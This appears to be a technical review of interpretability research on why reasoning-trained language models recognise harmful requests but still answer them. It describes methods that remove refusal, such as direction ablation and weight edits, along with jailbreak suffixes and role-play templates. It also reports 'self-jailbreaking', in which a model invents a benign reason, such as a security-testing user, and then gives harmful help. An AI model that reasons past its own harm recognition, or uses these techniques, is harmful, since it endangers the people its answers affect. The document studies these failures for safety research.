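# Harm recognition without refusal in reasoning-trained language models

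## How models learn to refuse, and five ways refusal can fail

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because an answer would help someone do harm. Language models are programs that continue text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers who turn one into a chat assistant train it to answer ordinary questions and decline dangerous ones. Since 2024 they have also built reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Many reasoning models answer harmful requests that comparable chat models refuse. Yet when researchers examine such a model's internals, ask it directly, or read its reasoning, they often find that it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers disagree about why these models recognize harm but don't refuse.

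### What refusal training does

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This gives it language and general knowledge but little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests paired with the answers they want, which are refusals when the requests are harmful. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it produces similar answers. Many developers also use preference optimisation, in which people or another model compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely.

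What a model learns from example refusals depends on their content. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on refusals that contained only a refusal statement, only a rationale, or both. Across four model families, the models trained on rationales alone answered harmless requests that look dangerous much more often, while their compliance with harmful requests stayed low. Models seem to learn to refuse more indiscriminately from stock refusal statements than from rationales.

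A chat model that writes no reasoning has to decide immediately whether to refuse, since its first words are already "Sorry" or "Sure". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) places this decision at the boundary between prompt and response. A reasoning model could decide there too, or at any point in the reasoning it writes before answering.

### How developers make a reasoning model

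A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, between two special markers, then writes the final answer. One way to teach this is supervised training, in which developers collect problems with worked reasoning and fine-tune the model to reproduce that reasoning. A thousand examples can be enough. When a stronger model wrote the traces, researchers call the procedure distillation. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek made two much-studied small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-8B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B), by fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples from its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

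Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, without needing worked reasoning. Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning and final number. A short program gives a reward of 1 to each attempt whose final number is 5,050 and 0 to the others. The training algorithm then makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more probable and the reasoning behind the others less probable. Developers repeat this over thousands of problems.

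The reward never mentions safety. A model that had lost every bit of its refusal training would collect exactly the same score as one that had kept it, so nothing in the procedure pushes back if a change that helps with arithmetic happens to damage refusal. Such damage is possible because the same weights serve both purposes. (The comparison of training methods comes later; RLVR is not obviously worse here than distillation.)

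Some developers add safety training. DeepSeek trained R1 in a reinforcement-learning stage with a safety reward built on 106,000 labelled prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about written safety policies in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training of this kind for the distilled DeepSeek models.

Saying that these distilled models "lost" their refusals can be misleading. By the same account, DeepSeek started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers usually compare R1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta built from the same pretrained model, so the comparison does not show one model before and after distillation. The starting point of R1-7B is less clear, because *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. s1.1-7B allows a clearer before-and-after comparison,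 because its developers fine-tuned a finished chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 science and puzzle problems with reasoning.

### Reading and changing a model's internals

Researchers study what happened to refusal by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In R1-8B, each token has a list of 4,096 activations at each layer. Their values change from layer to layer and depend on all the text before the token.

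The residual stream is the running total of those activations. Each layer reads this total, computes something from it, and adds the result back. An early layer's result stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, combines information from them according to those weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head could, for instance, carry the information that a request was about explosives to the position where the answer begins.

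A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. The usual way to find such a direction is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations over a set of harmless prompts from the average over a set of harmful ones. The resulting vector r points from "harmless" towards "harmful", though it may partly or wholly reflect other differences between the two sets.

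A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total to a probability, P = σ(w·h + b). In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on 256 examples to predict whether a model would refuse, and it was right more than 95% of the time on held-out examples. Because the refusals came from harmful prompts and the ordinary answers from everyday chat, a probe could score well on this data by detecting harm, or even topic, rather than refusal.

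Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction vector r to the activations during generation, x′ = x + αr, and observes how the output changes. If a larger α produces more refusals, the direction has some causal effect on refusal, which a probe alone cannot establish.

Ablation is the reverse test, in which researchers remove a direction or a component to see what depended on it. To ablate a direction r̂ of length one from an activation x, they compute x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂, which removes the part of x along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, ablating the horizontal direction turns the point (3, 4) into (0, 4). Researchers ablate an attention head by setting its output to zero.

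### The single refusal direction, and what became of it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer for each template token that follows the user's request. They kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set. When they ablated this vector throughout the model, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

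The same edit can be made permanently in the weights, which cost under five dollars of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. General ability hardly suffered, apart from a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. After the edit, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench set. Llama-2 7B did so for only 23% with its default system prompt, but for 80% without it.

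One of their smaller experiments may help explain how a model could recognise harm without refusing. A nonsense suffix, optimised to defeat refusal, reduced Qwen 1.8B's activation along the refusal direction to the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to that direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction, which was still in the prompt, to the suffix. The researchers note that they tested only one model and one suffix.

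They also concede that nobody knows what their direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only at a later step in the model's computation. Their method could not distinguish harm from refusal, because it compared harmful and harmless prompts in models that refuse nearly all the harmful ones and almost none of the harmless ones.

Later work has complicated the picture from several sides:

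- Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2 the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.
- Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging. They found several that work independently of one another, and whole cones (wedge-shaped regions of activation space) in which every direction controls refusal.
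- Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Typical similarities were only 0.4 to 0.6, yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect: more refusals of harmful requests, and more refusals of harmless ones alongside.
- *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces part of the simplicity to the training data. When example refusals open with a greater variety of first words, the refusal signal spreads over more dimensions, and removing a single direction does less.

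Reasoning models fit the original account even less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated refusal directions in four of them. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by a relative 5 to 30%. From here on, this report treats "the refusal direction" as one of several useful ways to influence refusal, not as its location in the model.

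### A model that names the harm and answers anyway

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, asked s1.1-7B to outline a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that the request was problematic, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. Its answer described social-engineering techniques in detail. Yong and Bach found this pattern across many reasoning models whose harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, or "attack success rate" in most papers) had risen steeply after reasoning training. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way to a harmful answer like this, it had also identified the request as harmful in its trace. The reasoning models helped with harmful requests even though they could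 recognise them. When asked directly whether each of 313 harmful prompts was safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95 to 99% of the time.

### Five explanations

We can describe refusal as a process with three steps. First, the model represents the request as harmful, which is harm recognition. Next, a mechanism we call the refusal gate, which may have several components, turns that recognition into a decision to decline. The model then writes the refusal. Training could damage this process in at least five ways.

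Erasure means that training removed the model's ability to recognize harm. Such a model answers a question about explosives as it would answer one about bread, because it no longer represents one as more harmful than the other. Results from chat models suggest that erasure is unlikely to be the general explanation for failed refusals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the models began to comply with new harmful requests while their internal recognition of harm barely changed.

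In loss of the refusal response, the model still recognizes harm but can no longer refuse. Machine-learning researchers call the general effect, in which new training overwrites an old skill, catastrophic forgetting. Yong and Bach contrast it with what they saw in reasoning models.

In disconnection, the model still recognises harm and can still refuse, but recognising harm no longer triggers a refusal signal.

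In an override failure, the signal arises but a stronger influence outweighs it. Yin and colleagues describe such a case in several poorly aligned reasoning models. The score on their refusal probe stays high through most of the trace, then drops sharply at the last few tokens. They attribute the drop to a small set of attention heads that work against refusal.

Rationalisation is a fault in the reasoning. The refusal gate still works, but the reasoning trace lowers the model's estimate of harm so much that, by the time the answer begins, it is too low to trigger refusal.

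The five kinds of failure should produce different results on four tests that researchers can run. In the last column, "perceived harm" means the model's internal estimate of how harmful the request is, measured at successive points in the trace.

| Explanation | Does a probe or direct question still find harm recognition? | Does adding the old refusal direction bring refusals back? | Does a refusal signal appear and then vanish? | Does perceived harm fall during the reasoning? |
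|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | No | Yes, but for harmless requests just as readily | No, it never appears | No, it is low from the start |
| Loss of the refusal response | Yes | No | No, it never appears | No |
| Disconnection | Yes | Yes | No, it never appears | No |
| Override | Yes | Yes, if the push is strong enough | Usually | No |
| Rationalisation | Yes at the start, more weakly by the end | Probably | It may fade along with perceived harm | Yes |

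Disconnection and override can both be called rewiring, because the model still recognises harm and can still refuse, but the connection between the two is faulty. With erasure, the model no longer recognises harm, and with loss of the refusal response, it can no longer refuse. Rationalisation leaves the connection intact but changes the information that passes from recognition to refusal.

For the second test, Yang and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and added them to related distilled models. Harmful compliance fell from 45% to 21% in R1-8B and from 59% to 27% in R1-7B. This is good evidence that the distilled models can still refuse, but poor evidence that their recognition of harm was intact, because adding a refusal direction also makes a model refuse harmless requests, such as a request to discuss yoga. A failure to restore refusal would also be hard to interpret,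 because training may have moved the direction without destroying the response. The second test can therefore distinguish disconnection from erasure only when combined with the first.

A fall in perceived harm also needs careful interpretation. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe on the first token of the trace predicts surprisingly well whether the final answer will be a refusal. If the outcome is largely settled by then, later reasoning that dismisses the harm could merely justify a decision already made. To count as rationalisation, the fall must cause the harmful answer, and showing this requires intervening on the reasoning itself.

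Rewiring and rationalisation can both occur in the same model. In s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach measured a strong internal lean towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun reasoning, and then a further drop in perceived harm as the model produced justifications in its trace. The first finding fits rewiring and the second fits rationalisation, presumably sometimes on the same request. The mixture can also differ between models given similar training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), where the reinforcement learning deliberately rewarded misbehaviour, 92% of the harmful answers from models first trained into a particular character followed reasoning that the rule did not apply. For GPT-OSS-20B the figure was 34%, and the model often gave no justification at all.

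## How to tell whether a model recognises harm

Researchers can check whether a model recognises that a request is harmful by asking the model, reading its reasoning trace, or training a linear probe on its activations. These methods measure different things, and each can overestimate how much the model recognises.

### Asking the model

The easiest test is to show the model a request and ask whether it is safe or unsafe. Models usually answer correctly. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three chat models with 4 to 14 billion parameters classified 96.5 to 100% of requests correctly. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested were correct 95 to 99% of the time.

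The harmful and harmless requests in Wang's test were easy to tell apart. Two of the four datasets contained everyday instructions and the other two contained openly harmful ones. None included harmless requests written to look dangerous.

The wording of the question can also affect the result. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B detected prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or document the model will process, using four different wordings. The model detected 11% of them with one wording and 93% with another. The second wording, which cast the model as a security analyst, also led it to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Wording probably matters less for openly harmful requests, because they are easier to spot than hidden instructions.

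Asking a model whether a request is harmful changes the task. A correct answer shows that the model can classify a request when told to, but not that it does so when a user simply makes the request. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) counted the cases in which a model identified a harm when asked about it, yet gave guidance when the same matter came up as a practical task. These made up 4% of the cases about trafficking and 79% of those about surveillance. Direct questions can't show whether the models recognised the harm in the surveillance tasks and helped anyway, or never considered it until someone asked.

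### Reading the reasoning trace

A model writes its trace while working on the actual request, so if it remarks there that the request is illegal, the remark is unprompted. Such a remark is better evidence than an answer to a direct question, but researchers still have to interpret it.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, distinguishes several cases. In some traces the model acknowledges that it should refuse, then overrides that judgement. In others it argues that the request isn't harmful. It may also add a warning to dangerous content it has already decided to provide, which the benchmark calls performative safety. A search for words like "illegal" would treat all of these alike, even though in the second case the model concludes that the request is harmless.

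Traces that name the harm are also a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well people, language models and probes could use traces from s1.1 and distilled DeepSeek models to predict whether the final answer to a harmful prompt would be safe. On s1.1-7B, GPT-4.1-nano reached an F1 score of 52 from the text and a linear probe on the trace's activations reached 69, while guessing scored 27. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score out of 100.) Seven graduate students also did worse than the probe on a smaller test. Those who first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the trace.

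On R1-8B, the probe had the best F1 score, but a text classifier beat it on another measure. The probe predicted whether the answer would be safe, which is different from detecting whether the model recognised harm.

A reasoning trace that never mentions harm is only weak evidence that the model failed to recognise it, because the model may represent a request as harmful without writing that down.

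### What a linear probe learns

A probe uses the model's activations h at a chosen layer and token, so it doesn't require asking the model a question or finding a written remark. It converts h into a probability with the formula given earlier, P = sigmoid(w·h + b). The probe labels the request harmful when P is above one half, which is when w·h + b is above zero.

Training adjusts w and b until P is high for the examples labelled harmful and low for the others. These labels are the probe's only definition of "harmful", so if the two sets of examples also differ in length, topic or phrasing, the probe can separate them by that difference instead.

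Suppose a researcher takes 200 harmful prompts from one dataset, all phrased as commands, and 200 harmless prompts from another, all phrased as questions. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has only two activations. The first is 4 for a command and 0 for a question. The second is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours the activation that differs most between the two sets, so it might produce the weights w = (2, 0.5) and the bias b = −4.25.

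| Prompt | h | w·h + b | P(harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write instructions for forging a passport | (4, 1) | 4.25 | 0.99 |
| What is the capital of Peru? | (0, 0) | −4.25 | 0.01 |
| Write instructions for baking bread | (4, 0) | 3.75 | 0.98 |
| What does a convincing forged passport need? | (0, 1) | −3.75 | 0.02 |

The training sets contain only prompts like the top two, so the probe scores 100% on them and would score 100% on new prompts from the same two datasets. It gets the other two prompts wrong. This model did represent harm, in its second activation, but the probe hardly used that activation. A probe could also score 100% on a model with no such activation, by using phrasing alone, so the score can't show that the model represents harm.

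To solve the problem, the researcher needs harmless commands and harmful questions in the training data. Rescaling the activations to the same spread, a common precaution, would not be enough, because the probe would then weight phrasing and harm equally and give both mixed prompts a probability of exactly 0.5.

### Probes that fail on new prompts

Wang and colleagues found that real probes can behave much like the one in the example. They trained probes on the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, using seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources.

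They then tested the probes on three unseen datasets and report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. It fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which contains only harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-27B labelled every HarmBench request harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first built a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences. It was usually more than 95% accurate on familiar data. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has happened, reached 94 to 98%. Wording alone was evidently enough to separate these datasets.

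Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63 to 92% of these cleaned prompts malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts to remove the instructional style, the probes correctly labelled 83 to 100% of them harmless. The probes also wrongly labelled as malicious 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

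This is strong evidence against these probes but much weaker evidence that the models can't recognise harm. When asked directly, three of the same models could tell the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, a distinction the probes had missed.

The collapse in accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench may also look worse than it was. Because those datasets contain only harmful requests, accuracy is the share of requests that score above the probe's cutoff. If every score drops on an unfamiliar dataset, accuracy can fall to zero even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Each probe had also learned from a single source of harmful prompts, which made shortcuts easy to learn.

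### How far probes can generalise

A measure called AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

Fomin trained probes on 18 datasets at once, with 105,000 prompts in all. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.996 on held-out prompts from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, which is a real drop but much smaller than Wang's accuracy figures suggest.

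The cause of the loss is still unknown. Shortcuts are a plausible explanation here too, because a classifier could name the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so identifying one of these was enough to predict the label. When Fomin removed the shortcut features he had identified, the AUC barely changed, but other features may have compensated.

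David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, borrowed from direct questioning by adding a short instruction after the user's message and reading the model's activations at the end of the instruction. They tested several instructions on three models and 13 datasets, always holding out the dataset under test.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to classify the message as malicious or benign raised the average AUC from 0.898 to 0.936. An instruction to classify it as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, raised it to 0.934. Adding an unrelated fact about the ocean or a request to read the message carefully made no difference. Either classification instruction raised the average AUC by about three points on Gemma-4-12B and by about one point or less on Qwen3.5-9B, which started near the maximum.

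Naming the real classes in the instruction helped at a strict cutoff. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's detection rate by about 20 points, while the A-or-B instruction lowered it by 8.

The gains on Gemma came with a large change in its activations. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts. Without an added instruction, these directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification instruction raised the similarity to 0.90. They also computed a single direction from all sources but one and tested it on the one left out. With the instruction, its AUC on Gemma rose from 0.74 to about 0.93. On Llama and Qwen, it was already 0.93 and 0.96 without an instruction.

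Those last two figures are better evidence of a general harm representation than any accuracy on familiar data, because the direction worked on a kind of attack that wasn't used to compute it. They still don't prove that the direction represents harm, because the datasets mix harmful requests with jailbreaks and prompt injections, which may share features other than harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

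The results on Gemma also suggest a possible problem with asking a model directly. If an instruction to classify reorganises a model's activations, the model's answer to "is this harmful?" may depend on a representation that the question helped to create. A researcher who wants to know what happens during an ordinary request has to read the activations without such an instruction.

### Information that is present but not used

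Even a probe that measures harm shows only that the information is available to the probe. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model's later layers have their own weights and may not use the probe's direction w at all.

Even in tasks unrelated to safety, information about the right answer can reach a model's final layer without determining its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to pick the right value from several candidates and picked a wrong one. A probe on the final layer recovered the right value in 74% of those trials, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

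In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a truth probe relies on also affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and used a probe to read truth from its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler components called features, they ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

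A high probe score doesn't establish that a model uses the information the probe found, and a probe can also miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. So a low probe score doesn't establish that the information has been erased.

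If a model recognises harm but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse, a probe for harm should give a high score even when the model's answer is harmful. We would see the same result if the probe had detected a feature of the wording that the model never uses. One way to tell these apart is to change the activations along the probe's direction and then ask the model whether the request is harmful. A change in its judgement would show that the direction influences how the model assesses harm, whether or not it still influences refusal.

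### Controls for a claim of persisting recognition

A claim that a model still recognises harm after reasoning training needs at least four controls:

- Out-of-distribution tests use prompts from datasets that played no part in training the probe. Researchers should report AUC as well as accuracy, since a shifted cutoff can make a useful probe look useless.
- Harmless prompts with alarming words show whether the probe is reacting to vocabulary. A classifier that has only the text of the prompts gives a baseline for how much wording can explain.
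- The same probe on a model never trained to refuse shows whether its score depends on safety training. Wang and colleagues tried this with three pretrained models. Their probes scored above 99% on familiar data and 33 to 47% on AdvBench, much like probes on the chat versions. A high score is therefore no sign that refusal training has survived, though it may still reflect knowledge of harm from pretraining.
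- A causal intervention changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures what happens to the model's judgements and refusals. A random direction of the same size serves as a comparison.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied the first three to R1-7B, R1-8B and two larger distilled DeepSeek models. For each model, Tsatsos trained a probe on its pretrained base model and applied it unchanged to the distilled model. The training data came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Each test used kinds of prompt absent from training.

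The probes scored an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the pretrained models, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.73. So the probes detected a signal beyond vocabulary, and it was present before any refusal training. Distillation left this signal largely intact, changing the AUC by about 0.01 at most.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees during distillation. A probe can still work after this rotation because its score depends only on the part of the activations that lies along its own direction, w. In a simple model, after a rotation by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the available separation between the two classes, or 87% at 30 degrees. The actual probes kept 88 to 98%. Directions unrelated to safety mostly rotated by similar amounts, so the change doesn't seem to be specific to harm.

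The results were weaker on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 on the pretrained models, compared with 0.64 for the text-only classifier. They flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts, and 38 to 68% when applied to the distilled models, so they evidently respond in part to the appearance of harm. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench, which supports the suspicion that shifted cutoffs explain some of the collapse in Wang's experiments.

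Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that a model's internal harm reading follows how explicit the wording is, and is lower on harmful requests that the model answers than on those it refuses. A probe with a good average score on a benchmark of harmful requests may therefore do badly on the ones the model answers, so researchers need to report its scores on those separately.

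A probe that worked before distillation still worked after it, which is evidence that distillation did not erase information about harm from these four models. Tsatsos did not measure refusals or make causal interventions, so the results do not show whether the models use that information when answering.

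## Harm recognition and refusal as separate signals

A model can carry information about harm, as Tsatsos's distilled models did, without refusing any requests. This is possible only if refusal depends on a signal at least partly separate from harm recognition. Researchers have looked for this separation mainly in chat models, which refuse often and start refusing at a known point, between the end of the request and the first word of the answer.

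### Two positions in the prompt

Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few special tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared a chat model's activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. Attention gives both positions access to the whole request, so any difference between their activations comes from how the model processes the request.

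When the researchers deleted the template tokens, the models refused harmful requests from AdvBench much less often. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 58.9%, Qwen2-7B's from 98% to 81.3%, and Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85.3%. Part of the refusal signal apparently forms only while the model processes the template, but deleting the template also makes the prompt unfamiliar, which alone might weaken refusals.

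To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues needed requests on which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that the models refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a way of trading on the stock market. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, those of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each exceptional request by how much closer its activations h were to the first average than to the second:

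s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

At the last token of the request, the answered harmful requests mostly scored above zero and the refused harmless ones below it, so the activations grouped by harm. At the last template token the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model refused. Of these two positions and the ones between them, only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of exception by harm in all three models.

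However, the answered harmful requests differed between the two positions. With the template in place, the models refuse almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers added requests from a broader dataset, Sorry-Bench. Some of the reversal could come from that change of dataset, but the refused harmless requests, which all came from XSTest, show the same reversal.

### A question that reverses the reply

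Zhao and colleagues used these averages to compute a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Raising perceived harm can therefore trigger a refusal, but not reliably.

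The low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions, about 0.1 in Llama 2, is weaker evidence of separation than it looks. The directions come from different token positions, and a model may represent the same thing differently at different positions. A better test would use prompts where the model would answer with different words depending on whether it was recognizing harm or refusing.

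To separate harm recognition from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judged the request harmful would therefore start with a word of agreement, while a general push towards refusing would favour "No".

| Request | Change to the activations | Usual reply |
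|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

Intervening on the two directions tests their causal effects, which a probe cannot do. The harmfulness direction changed how the model classified the request, while the refusal direction made refusal wording more likely but had little effect on that classification.

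The researchers didn't test the two directions in quite the same way. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had almost no effect when added only to the request. They also had to adapt the question to each model, since small models sometimes ignored it and answered the request.

A later attempt to repeat the result partly succeeded. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements by steering along a harm direction. The same method initially flipped 23% of judgements in Llama-3.1-8B, but it flipped none in a stricter test that matched steering strength and compared the harm direction with a random one. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also report that the two signals are causally separate in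 chat models.

A single harmfulness direction also averages over categories of harm that the model represents somewhat differently. Zhao and colleagues computed one direction per category in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89. They then tried to make the model judge requests in this category harmless. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction worked on all of the requests, subtracting the average over all categories worked on 52%, and subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked on 32%. An experiment that uses one general harm direction can therefore miss much of what the model represents.

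### Chat models that stop refusing

Zhao and colleagues measured harm recognition and refusal separately, so they could test which one changes when a chat model complies. They averaged the score s over all layers at the last token of each request and counted the request as recognised as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the share of answered harmful requests that met this criterion.

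| Why the model answered | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix optimised to defeat refusal | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Elaborate role-play template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Request rephrased persuasively | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |
| No jailbreak | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

The nonsense suffixes suppressed refusal but left harm recognition almost unchanged, which is consistent with rewiring. Persuasive rephrasing also suppressed refusal, but it often lowered perceived harm too. Rationalisation would have a similar effect, but the model would write the persuasive argument itself, in its reasoning trace.

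The last row suggests that a model does not always recognise the harm in a request it answers. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of these plainly worded requests registered as harmless. Many of them may be borderline cases, since Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe prompts, flagged only 37 to 59% of them.

Zhao and colleagues got a clearer result from fine-tuning. They trained models to comply, using answers obtained by steering each model away from refusal, and harm recognition barely changed however many examples they used.

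The refusal signal also survived fine-tuning. The researchers computed a new direction at the last template token, from accepted harmless requests to the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models now answered. Adding this direction to harmless requests still produced refusals, though slightly fewer as the number of training examples grew. So these models seem to have kept both harm recognition and the ability to refuse, but lost the connection between them.

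That comes close to demonstrating disconnection, but in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on a few hundred direct answers. DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 samples, most of them unrelated to harm, and training on that scale could change more.

### Where the two signals come from

If developers add the refusal gate late in training, on top of existing harm recognition, further training might damage one without damaging the other. Testing this requires copies of a model saved throughout its development. Few developers publish these copies, but Ai2 did for OLMo-3-7B, and Reblitz-Richardson used them to trace both signals.

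The earlier of the two signals represents moral content in general. Reblitz-Richardson took three datasets of short texts, including fables and everyday moral choices, and computed the average difference in activations between morally loaded and neutral texts in each. In one pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the first text and only slows down for her in the second. The three resulting directions span a three-dimensional region of activation space, which the paper calls the moral subspace.

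Reblitz-Richardson then tracked this subspace through 25 saved states of the model. Its cosine similarity to the final pretrained version was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pretraining and reached 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. It was still 0.757 after preference optimisation and stayed between 0.757 and 0.759 throughout reinforcement learning. A linear probe for moral content was 100% accurate in every state, but perfect accuracy can't reveal a modest loss of information, so the steady cosine similarity is more informative.

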